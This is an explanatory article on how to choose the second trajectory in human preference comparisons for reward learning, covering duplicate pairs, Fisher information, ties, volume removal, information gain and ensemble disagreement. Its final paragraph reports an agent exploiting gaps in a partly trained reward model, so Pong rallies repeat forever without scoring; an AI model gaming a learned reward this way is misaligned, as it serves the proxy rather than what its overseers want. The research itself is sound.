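# Choosing the second trajectory in a human preference comparison

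## Preference queries and what a duplicate pair teaches

Learning from preference comparisons is a way of training an AI system on human judgement. A person looks at two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program estimates a scoring rule from many such choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score well. Engineers use the method when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 comparisons themselves, which took them under an hour.

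Human time is scarce, so a good deal depends on which two trajectories the person sees. The first is easy to get by running the system and recording what happens. The second needs more thought, because another run often repeats the first, and comparing two identical trajectories gives no information about the person's preferences.

### From answers to scores

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to one customer's door. It can go along the high street or a canal path, and both trips take the same time. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes on one trip. For a language model, the trajectory is the text or tool calls it produces. A segment is a short clip of a trajectory. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a trained neural network. A rollout is one run of that policy from a given starting state. In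 a preference query, a person sees two trajectories or segments and says which is better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments lasted one to two seconds, and paid contractors took an average of three to five seconds per query.

To use the answers, the learning program fits a reward model, a function r that gives each piece of behaviour a score. It also needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

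P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of four gives 0.98. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the customer cares only about how much of the trip the robot spends on quiet streets. Let x be that distance in hundreds of metres, and let the score be r = w·x, where w is the unknown weight that the program has to estimate. The canal trip has x = 3 and the high-street trip has x = 1, so the difference d is 2. If the true weight is 1, the customer picks the canal trip 88% of the time.

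Fitting means choosing the w that makes the recorded answers most probable. Each answer changes the estimate by an amount proportional to (y − p)·d, where p is the probability that the current model gives to A, and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. An unexpected answer therefore changes the estimate much more than an expected one. If A and B are the same trip, d = 0, so the estimate stays the same whichever option the customer chooses, and p is 0.5 for every possible w. A probability distribution over w doesn't change either, because the update multiplies every candidate's probability by the same 0.5. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) note in *Asking Easy Questions* that the robot gains "no information at all" from a query with identical options.

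Researchers disagree about what r should measure when people see only a clip. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted reward inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where the clip leads. In their example, two clips each lose one point per step for two steps, but only one heads for the goal. Both sum to −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, though most people would clearly prefer the one heading for the goal. They instead score a clip by its regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best available, and found that this better predicted the choices of human subjects in a grid world. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prefer to add to the summed reward the value that the person expects after the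 clip ends, even if that expectation is mistaken. The choice of definition affects which pairs count as close, but the difference between identical trajectories is always zero because each definition gives a trajectory only one score.

### How often two runs coincide

Duplicates would matter little if they were rare. Let p(τ) be the probability that a rollout produces trajectory τ. Two independent rollouts both produce τ with probability p(τ)², so they produce the same trajectory with probability Σp(τ)², summed over all trajectories.

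If the delivery robot takes the high street 90% of the time and the canal 10%, two plain rollouts follow the same route with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. On average, the customer would compare a trip with itself in 82 of every 100 queries. To collect 100 pairs that show both routes, the operator would need about 556 queries. At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per query, the 82 duplicates would take between four and seven minutes, unless the operator screens them out beforehand or makes the second run take the other route (forced divergence).

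More decisions help, but only partly. If the robot also chooses a side of the street and an entrance to the building, each with its own independent 90/10 split, the probability of a duplicate is 0.82³, or 55%, which leaves 45 pairs in 100 that differ. Nearly all of the duplicates (96%) show the default trip twice. Of the 45 pairs that differ, about 36 differ in only one decision, which may well be one the customer does not care about, such as the side of the street.

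| Policy | Duplicates per 100 queries | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| One 50/50 decision | 50 | 50 |
| One 90/10 decision | 82 | 18 |
| One 99/1 decision | 98 | 2 |
| Three independent 90/10 decisions | 55 | 45 |

The problem therefore grows as a policy's behavior becomes more consistent. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) used a planner that proposes a batch of action sequences, keeps the best, and repeats, so each round's proposals are more alike than the last round's. They drew their queries from all the rounds, reasoning that pairs from the final round alone might be too similar for people to label reliably.

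The calculation assumes that both rollouts start from the same state and that the environment responds the same way each time. Exact repeats are rarer when these conditions fail. Christiano and colleagues, for example, cut their clips from ongoing play, so the two segments in a query generally began in different states. The calculation also counts only exact repeats, but a duplicate pair is any query whose two trajectories are identical in everything the learner can use. If it rains on only one of two canal trips, and the reward model uses only the distance on quiet streets, the pair still teaches nothing. The sum should therefore group trajectories by what the learner can use, which can only raise the total.

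### Pairs that differ too much

It would be natural to conclude that the second trajectory should be as different from the first as possible. The Bradley–Terry formula does not support that. Statisticians measure how much an observation should teach about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information; the variance of an estimate made from many observations is roughly one divided by their total information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the measure to reward models for language models. With a single feature, the information that one comparison carries about the weight is

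I(w) = p(1 − p)·d².

The formula does not include the person's answer. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes in its proof that the curvature of the log-likelihood is the same whichever option the person picks. So, given a guess at w, a program can calculate how informative a query is before anyone answers it.

The two factors work against each other. A larger d increases the weight's effect on the answer, but it also drives p towards 1, where p(1 − p), the variance of the answer, vanishes. The table below gives the values for a true weight of 1. Its last column repeats the calculation assuming that one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues did in their model.

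| Difference d | Probability p | Information about w | Information if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The third column peaks at about 0.44, near d = 2.4, where the customer gives the expected answer 92% of the time. At d = 2, 100 queries estimate the weight to within about ±0.15. Matching that precision would take nearly 2,000 queries at d = 8 and about 17,000 at d = 0.1. Shen and colleagues compare the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about how good either player is. Random answers make lopsided pairs far less informative still, because a surprising answer at d = 8 is then almost certainly a slip and no longer counts as evidence about w.

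*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a single label holds the most information about the reward difference near a 50–50 split. This is consistent with the table, which concerns information about the weight. Information about the gap r(A) − r(B) is p(1 − p), which is largest when the gap is zero, but knowing the gap between two nearly identical trips is not useful. The program needs the weight, which it will apply to trips nobody has compared. Information about the weight is p(1 − p) multiplied by d², which is small for near-duplicates. The paper also warns that tired or hurried labellers provide less information. In its model, attention scales the effect of the reward difference on the answer, so halving attention cuts the information near an even split to a quarter.

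The curve's peak depends on the weight the program is trying to find. If the true weight were 0.25, the best difference would be about 9.6, and the pair at d = 8, nearly worthless in the table, would be very informative. Selection by information gain deals with this by averaging over the weights that remain plausible. When behaviour has several features, a pair gives information only about those in which its trajectories differ.

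### Forced choices, ties and skips

A query can waste the person's answer if the two trajectories are identical, if the person cannot tell them apart, or if the answer was predictable. These faults need different remedies, partly because detecting each one takes different information. A program can catch identical pairs by comparing the recordings before anyone sees them. Only the person knows whether a difference is visible. Whether an answer was predictable depends on what the reward model has already learned, which the person cannot see.

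Interfaces differ in the answers they allow. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models from human feedback contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of the chatbot Claude, that has no midpoint, so raters must favor one side. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they did not understand what was going on, and, for the Atari games, to use "can't tell" as little as possible. A tie entered the database as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded the "can't tell" answers.

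When the two trajectories are identical, the choice of answer buttons hardly matters to the fit. A forced answer is random, but its effect is multiplied by d = 0. A tie sets y to 0.5, and the update is again zero. Skipping may save the rater a moment, but most of the work on the query is already done by then.

The available response buttons matter when a person cannot tell two trajectories apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The trajectories in this near-duplicate pair differ so little that the answer is close to a coin toss. In their user study, 15 people compared simulated behaviours and 12 compared motions of a real robot arm. One of the two methods for choosing queries produced several pairs that participants said they could not distinguish, but the study required them to choose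 anyway. A random answer about a difference as small as 0.2 metres per second does little damage, because a small d also keeps the push small. Random answers do harm when the program records a large difference that the person cannot see. Suppose one route wears out the delivery robot's battery and the video does not show it. Forced answers split evenly, and over many queries the fitted weight on battery wear drifts towards zero, as it would if the customer did not mind battery wear. A tie label has the same average effect with less noise, while a skip leaves the weight unchanged. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem with their simulated robots, whose standard reward functions penalise large motor torques. They removed the penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torque.

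When the person sees the difference and has no preference, skipping the comparison is a mistake, because "These two routes are equally good" is useful information about the customer. Knox and colleagues note that the plain Bradley–Terry formula assigns ties a probability of zero, even though the usual loss function accepts half-votes. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970), that reserve some probability for a tie. Bıyık and colleagues use a model of the Rao–Kupper form, with a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices. At δ = 1, the probability of an "about equal" answer is 46% for an identical pair, 22% for a pair whose scores differ by 2, and 4% for a pair whose scores differ by 4. A tie between two visibly different trips is therefore evidence that their scores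 are close. But a tie on an identical pair has a probability of 46% whatever the customer values, so it provides no information about the reward, even under this model.

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether ties help by running 100 simulated users through four tasks, once using the "about equal" answers and once discarding them. Using them sped up learning in three tasks and made very little difference in the fourth. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks, also used simulated teachers, which are programs that answer from a known reward function. One teacher always picked the segment with the higher true reward, another declared a tie when the two totals were close, and a third skipped the query when both segments scored poorly. On a hard task, a four-legged walking robot, training with either of the other two teachers worked better than training with the one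 that always chose. This is decent evidence against forcing people to choose between nearly equal segments, although a simulated teacher computes the true totals and never calls a tie because it failed to notice something. There is less evidence from people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation of its experiments, and explains that such data is expensive to collect.

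Ties can also make up most of the answers. In Atari games where points are rare, two clips often both earn nothing, and the simulated teacher that Christiano and colleagues used for comparison then rated them equal. The researchers judged that such ties still gave the reward model significant information, provided they were not too common.

The "tie" and "skip" buttons don't filter out pairs whose answer is already known. If one trip follows the canal and the other ends with the robot in the water, the customer answers confidently and has no reason to click either button. The customer can easily distinguish the two trips, but the comparison is useless once the reward model predicts the answer. Such pairs also carry a small risk. At d = 8, a correct answer moves the weight by about 0.003, while a mistaken click moves it by 8 in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues guard against this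 by allowing for random answers in their model, reasoning that people make errors at some constant rate however large the difference in reward.

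## Computing the most informative pair, from 2012 onward

A program can estimate how informative the answer to a query will be before anyone gives it, so it can search many possible pairs and ask only about the best one. Roboticists have worked on this search since the early 2010s. Much of the difficulty is in defining "best". Under one popular definition, a pair of identical trajectories received the top score.

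### Two policies from one state

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked an expert which of two short runs, both starting in the same state, was closer to the desired behaviour. A simulator produced the runs from two different policies. The learner estimated the expert's ideal policy without a reward model. It represented a policy as a list of 12 to 100 numbers, θ, which set the chance of each action in each state.

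The method is Bayesian: it gives every θ a prior probability and revises these probabilities after each answer. To revise them, it needs the chance that an expert whose ideal policy is θ would prefer run A to run B. The distance between two runs is the sum, over time steps, of the gap between their states and the gap between their actions. Let D(A, θ) be the average distance between run A and the runs that policy θ would produce from the same start. Then

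P(A preferred to B | θ) = Φ((D(B, θ) − D(A, θ))/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the logistic function, and s sets how noisy the expert is. If A and B are identical, the probability is 0.5 for every θ, so a duplicate teaches nothing here either. No simple formula gives the revised probabilities, so the program draws a sample of plausible policies from them.

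Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the pair. In one, query by disagreement, the program draws a starting state and two plausible policies, and estimates how far apart their runs would be. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the expert sees one run from each policy. Otherwise the program tries another starting state, and after a set number of failures it uses the most different pair it found. The threshold is set where Φ equals 0.95, which means roughly that if one of the two policies were the ideal one, the expert would pick its run 19 times in 20.

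Expected belief change compares many candidate pairs before asking about any of them. For each pair, the program calculates how the probabilities of all policies would shift after either answer and adds up the sizes of the shifts. The pair's score is the average of the two totals, weighted by how likely each answer is, so a duplicate scores zero. The calculation takes about ten times as long as query by disagreement.

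In the experiments, a simulated teacher answered every query by comparing runs with the formula above, using a hand-designed policy for each of four standard control problems. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match what it learned from 50 chosen by expected belief change. Choosing queries this way also helped a good deal in cart-pole, where the learner must balance a pole on a moving cart. In both problems many different policies behave almost identically, so two policies drawn at random often produced runs that were hard to tell apart.

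Selection barely helped in the other two problems. In acrobot, a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough. In the bicycle problem, the researchers started every run close to balance, because from most other positions the bicycle spirals out of control whatever the policy does. This had already removed most of the near-duplicates. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every problem except the bicycle one.

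These conditions were favourable because the teacher answered using the same formula the learner assumed. A human expert might care more about a fall in the last second than about a sum of distances.

### Volume removal and the identical query

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned a reward instead of a policy. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed. Their program computed both trajectories from scratch by searching over continuous motions that obeyed the physics of the system, such as a car driving among other cars.

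Each possible list of weights is a point in a space, and the program chose each question to remove as much of that space as it could. If people never made mistakes, a comparison would separate the weights that favour A from those that favour B, and the answer would eliminate one group. Because people do make mistakes, each point instead keeps a fraction of its probability equal to the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, and the rest counts as removed. Before trying the method on people, Sadigh and colleagues tested it in a driving task with simulated answers, where it converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not select or compute their queries.

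Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in the objective. Let m be the probability of answer A, averaged over all the weights that remain plausible. Answer A has probability m and removes 1 − m of the volume. Answer B has probability 1 − m and removes m. The expected removal is therefore

V = 2m(1 − m),

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at m = 0.5. Now show the person the same trajectory twice. Each option has probability 0.5 whatever the weights are, so m = 0.5 and V takes its largest possible value. With K identical options, the same argument gives 1 − 1/K, again the maximum.

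Every point in the space loses half its probability, so when the program rescales the probabilities to add up to one, they return to what they were before the question. Volume removal measures the loss before this rescaling.

The published proof squares each choice probability before averaging over the weights, while the formula that the program optimises averages first. A pair of identical trajectories reaches the maximum with either formula. The order matters for other pairs, and the figures below use the program's formula.

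Volume removal had nonetheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the objective has many peaks, and that a search which improves a pair step by step tends to stop at a peak near where it started. The pair at that peak may well be informative, and a more thorough search could have produced worse questions.

Avoiding exact duplicates does not solve the problem, because V depends only on m. A pair that everyone would answer at random gets the same score as a pair that half the plausible customers would confidently answer one way and half the other. The problem is worst at the start of learning. If the program initially treats every list of weights and its opposite as equally likely, then m is 0.5 for every pair, and all questions tie.

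### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward once the person answers. They measured uncertainty by entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 bet has 0.47, and a certainty has none. For weights w, the gain from a query is

I = H(w) − average of H(w | answer).

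Calculating this directly would mean working out a new set of beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate pair. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. An answer multiplies the probability of each w by P(answer | w)/P(answer), and the gain is the average logarithm of that factor. Splitting the logarithm into its two parts gives

I = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights the person might have. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

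In the delivery robot example, suppose the customer is equally likely to like quiet streets (w = 1) or to dislike them just as strongly (w = −1). The table shows how informative each of four pairs of trips is. The choice probabilities are for a customer who likes quiet streets, and they swap for one who dislikes them.

| Difference d in quiet distance | Choice probabilities | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal | Expected belief change |
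|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5/0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55/0.45 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2.2 | 0.9/0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Very large | 1/0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit in every row because the two kinds of customer cancel out. Volume removal depends only on that balance, so it gives all four pairs the same score. Information gain also subtracts the person's uncertainty, which is the only reason its scores differ between rows. The last column applies the 2012 rule to the two rewards as if they were policies. This rule ranks the pairs in the same order as information gain, so the older method did not have the flaw that appeared in 2017.

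Bigger differences help here because the two kinds of customer disagree about which trip is better. If w were either 1 or 2, both would favour the canal. The gain would be 0.026 bits at d = 1 but only about 0.0002 bits at d = 8, where either customer would almost certainly pick the canal. Choosing pairs by information gain therefore avoids both pairs with predictable answers and pairs that each customer would answer at random, without a separate rule for either.

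To compute the information gain, the program samples plausible lists of weights (100 in the experiments), calculates the probability of each answer under each list, and compares each answer's average probability with its individual values. This takes computation of the same order as volume removal. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) extended volume removal to choosing several queries at once, and Bıyık and colleagues note that such extensions also work with information gain.

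### Tests with simulated users and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two objectives on an abstract linear system, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching among obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random lists of weights and simulated a teacher who answered according to each list. They measured learning by the cosine similarity between the true weights and the program's estimates, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The program learned faster with information gain in all four tasks.

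The researchers used each objective to choose from 500,000 pairs they had made with random actions. In three of the tasks, they repeated the comparison with a search over continuous actions and got the same result. The simulated teacher also made fewer mistakes on information-gain queries than on volume-removal queries, though only slightly fewer than on random ones. The reduction was clearest early on, when a symmetric prior would give every pair the same volume-removal score.

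In the user study, each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each objective, in random order and without knowing which objective had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks: the car, the tossing robot and the real arm (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced most of the pairs that participants could not tell apart, and the difference between the two objectives was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot.

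The ease of the questions is weak evidence on its own, because a question with an obvious answer is easy but may provide no information. In the car and tossing tasks only, the researchers therefore optimised a trajectory for each learned reward and asked participants which they preferred. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory optimised for the reward learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The faster learning was measured in simulations, where the learned weights could be compared with the true ones.

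The "About Equal" button used in the simulations makes volume removal less likely to favour duplicates. With the threshold δ at 1, the answer to an identical pair is "About Equal" 46% of the time and each trajectory 27% of the time. The expected removal is one minus the sum of the squared average probabilities, which is 0.64 for this pair. Three equally likely answers would give 0.67, so a duplicate is no longer the global optimum.

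The improvement is narrow, because volume removal with the button still ranks a duplicate above the most informative question available. That question, a pair that half the plausible customers would certainly answer with A and the other half with B, scores only 0.5. Unsurprisingly, information gain kept its lead in the simulations with the button. The button still helped information gain when each simulated user had a different threshold that the program was not given.

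### When to stop asking

The same kind of question yields less information as answers accumulate. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information gain of every query. The program selects the query with the highest net value and stops when that value is negative.

For the pair in the table with choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot's first question is expected to yield 0.53 bits of information. If the customer picks the canal, the odds that this customer likes quiet streets become 90 to 10, and a second question of the same kind is expected to yield 0.21 bits. After another canal answer, a third would yield 0.03 bits. If the robot asks a question only when it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits, it would stop after two.

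The researchers tested the rule with simulated users. They set a lower cost for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, reasoning that people find such pairs easier to interpret. They tuned the cost on 100 users and tested it on 100 others. In every task, the total information gained, minus the costs, came close to the best achievable.

They also offer a proof that the rule is optimal, but it only compares stopping now with asking a fixed number of further questions, and leaves out plans that depend on the answers. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.25 bits and the customer has picked the canal once. The next question is worth 0.21 bits, so the robot stops under the rule. But there is an 18% chance that the customer would pick the high street, which would return the odds to 50/50 and make the following question worth 0.53 bits again. A robot that asks once more, and continues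 only if the customer picks the high street, gains about 0.01 bits on average over one that stops, so the rule is not optimal against every plan, though the loss is tiny in this example.

All these methods look only one question ahead. Bıyık and colleagues argue that, with about three times as many questions as the best possible sequence, the program should still gain at least 95% of the information that sequence would provide. However, their proof uses a result about sets of questions, whereas the robot picks each question after hearing the previous answer. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) state in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that picking the question with the highest information gain each time has no known theoretical guarantee. Bıyık is an author of both papers, and the later statement is safer to rely on.

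### Uncertainty that does not affect behaviour

Information gain counts any expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even one that would not change what the robot does. Suppose the customer's weight w is either 1 or 5. The canal trip is best under both, so the robot will take it whatever it learns. Asking the customer to compare the canal with the high street still has an information gain of 0.06 bits, because a customer with a weight of 1 sometimes picks the high street and a customer with a weight of 5 almost never does.

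One alternative is to start from behaviour. In 2019, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, who were modelling encounters between aircraft, looked for two plausible lists of weights that were far apart and showed the expert the best trajectory under each. However, the distance between weights does not reliably predict the distance between trajectories. The weights 1 and 5 are far apart, but both lead to the canal, so the query would be a duplicate pair.

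Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a different measure in 2020. They scored two lists of weights by regret, which is the reward that the robot would lose by acting on one list when the other was true. If A is the best trajectory under w and B is the best under w′, the score is

P(w)·P(w′)·[R(A) − R(B) + R′(B) − R′(A)],

where R and R′ are the rewards under w and w′. For weights of 1 and 5, A and B are the same trip and the score is zero. For weights of 1 and −0.5, A is the canal and B is the high street. The robot would lose 2 points by wrongly taking the high street and 1 point by wrongly taking the canal, so the bracket comes to 3. With only these two trips available, the rule would ask whether the customer likes quiet streets and would never ask how much.

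Ellis and colleagues report that, with simulated answers, regret queries find the best trajectory faster than information gain does. However, the program must be able to compute the best trajectory for any reward it considers, which is often hard. A designer may also want more than one best trajectory, such as a reward that ranks all trajectories correctly or one that still works on a different robot.

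Ellis and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a function f that measures how well two rewards agree in the respects that matter. The program picks the query after which two rewards drawn at random from its beliefs should agree most. Taken literally, this would require fresh samples for every possible answer to every query. They show that samples from the current beliefs are enough. For each answer q, the program computes

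average of [P(q | w)·P(q | w′)·f(w, w′)] ÷ P(q),

and adds up the results over the answers. Pairs of rewards that would both make q likely count for more, because both would survive that answer. For a duplicate, every P is 0.5 and the total is simply the current average of f, so the score records no progress. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the probability that the program will assign to w after the answer.

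They tested the method with three choices of f. One measures whether two rewards predict the same answers, another whether they rank trajectories alike, and the third is EPIC, an established distance between reward functions. A simulated teacher answered every query and agreed with its true reward about 95% of the time. In an artificial task with 15 features, the program learned in one setting and was scored in another, where ten of the features had different distributions. In a simulated feeding task, it learned where to hold a spoon with one model of robot arm, for use on another. In a writing task, it learned from Reddit comments about pets' health and was scored on comments about philosophy. The new method beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%.

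Some of the improvement over information gain may come from using information about where the robot will work, and some from ignoring irrelevant weights. The experiments do not separate the two, because every test involved a move to a new setting, which the new method's f could take into account but information gain did not use. The choice of f also did not always have the expected effect. In the writing task, the version designed to predict answers was better at ranking than the version designed for ranking.

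### Neural reward models and unevenly taught features

The methods so far need samples of plausible weights, which are easy to draw when the reward has only a few features. A neural network has far too many weights for this. Even a small one with two hidden layers of 64 units has more than 4,000, and their covariance matrix would have over 16 million entries.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track only the combinations of weights that matter most. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network on a few labelled pairs and records how the weights move during training. It then finds the 200 directions in which they moved most, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries. An extended Kalman filter, a tool engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, updates the estimate after each preference answer. The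 program can then draw any number of plausible networks and calculate information gain for every pair in a pool.

The main experiments used 12 robot-control datasets, 60 queries per run, and labels from a simulated teacher. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of separately trained networks, partly because it learns from each new answer without reprocessing earlier ones.

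Zhou and Biyik tested all five methods with three selection rules: information gain, ensemble disagreement (the spread of predictions among several reward models), and the entropy of the predicted answer. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with every method. Entropy failed because it counts all of the robot's uncertainty about the answer, so a pair of identical trajectories gets the maximum score of 1 bit.

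Better selection did not lead to better behaviour, though. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well across all the methods, and as well as or slightly worse than a policy trained on the true reward. None of the methods predicted answers well when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to disagreement among the annotators. The filter assumes a single peak of plausible rewards, which fits one person's answers better than a crowd's.

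People's demonstrations can also leave gaps. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that a program which treats such demonstrations as reliable about every feature starts with wrong beliefs about the neglected one and uses its early queries to correct them. Their program first sorts the features into well-taught, underspecified, and irrelevant to the task. It keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the underspecified ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It still selects pairs by information gain, and because the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected feature, it picks pairs that differ in that feature.

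The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. The program then assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone, so two trajectories that match on it are duplicates. If the feature is distance from the person, comparing two trajectories that pass at the same distance adds no information, even if they take visibly different routes past the laptop.

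In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup, with a program standing in for the human teacher, revising the starting beliefs improved performance over ordinary information gain by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four queries. Explanations helped at first, but when only one feature was underspecified, performance peaked early and then declined. Answers about one feature in isolation cannot show how to balance it against the others. The learning program can also misjudge which features need attention, and it starts at a disadvantage if it discards a correct belief.

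Twelve people then answered ten queries per task in the coffee scene under all four combinations of ordinary or revised beliefs, with or without explanations. Revised beliefs and explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them. One said they liked balancing the features themselves.

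Merker and colleagues tested the questions under helpful conditions. They gave the program the correct list of neglected features and told participants the robot's objectives, so people answered according to a stated goal rather than their own tastes. The program also chose from a fixed bank of trajectories. If no two trajectories in the bank differ much in their distance from the person, no selection rule can produce a useful question about that distance. Tung, Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection to fixed trajectory sets, and their system, CRED, uses counterfactuals to generate new trajectories.

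## Picking pairs from a learning agent's recorded behaviour, from 2017 onward

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use it on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, where earlier ways of building a query are hard to apply. Sadigh and colleagues could compute a trajectory because they had equations for how their cars moved. Wilson and colleagues could start their simulator in any state, but in a task with many dimensions, most states picked at random would never occur in a run.

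Christiano and colleagues showed people segments of an agent's recorded play instead of constructing behaviour for them to judge. An agent learning a hard Atari game already plays for thousands of hours, so their program only had to choose which two segments to show. This takes much less computation than searching over possible motions, but people can only compare things the agent has already done.

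### How the 2017 system chose its pairs

The system runs three processes at once. The first runs the current policy and trains it to score higher under the reward model. The second cuts segments from the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to the person's answers. The pairs therefore change as the agent's behaviour changes.

Segments last 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer clips the time they took grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which that proportion held. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained network and are collected before learning starts. The rate of comparisons then falls, reaching half its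 initial value by two million frames.

The reward model consists of three networks, and the program averages their normalised scores. Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so each sample repeats some answers and omits others. The networks' predictions should therefore be similar for behaviour that many answers cover and differ for the rest. The program draws ten times as many random candidate pairs as it needs, and each network predicts which segment the person will prefer. The program keeps the pairs with the highest ensemble disagreement, meaning those on which the predictions vary most.

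The person then picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Contractors had instructions to judge only what happened on screen. For example, if the Atari player was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat its play as average.

How well disagreement avoids duplicates depends on how the program measures it. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues use the variance of the predicted probabilities. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) instead use p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favour segment A. The table applies both measures to four pairs of trips by the delivery robot, with made-up predictions from three models. The last column gives the entropy of the average prediction.

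| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Variance of predictions | Variance of votes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trips | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Nearly identical trips | 0.51, 0.52, 0.49 | 0.0002 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Canal trip against a trip that ends in the water | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Different trips that the models dispute | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

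Only the variance of the predictions singles out the last pair. A 51% prediction for A counts as the same vote as a 90% prediction, so vote counting cannot distinguish a pair on which the models strongly disagree from a pair of nearly identical trajectories. Vote counting is also very coarse with three models, because every split vote scores 2/9.

### Disagreement against random choice

To test whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, Christiano and colleagues tried choosing them at random instead. A simulated teacher supplied all the labels, 700 per run on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. They report that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. They call disagreement a crude approximation and say that a program should ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

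All the runs with contractors chose pairs by disagreement, with no random-pair runs for comparison. On the robot tasks, the contractors' answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated teacher's to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. These results are good evidence that people can train such a system, but they don't show whether active selection saved the contractors any time.

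They also tested when the program should ask its questions. If it gathered all its answers at the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the task, and the agent exploited the gaps. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots forever.

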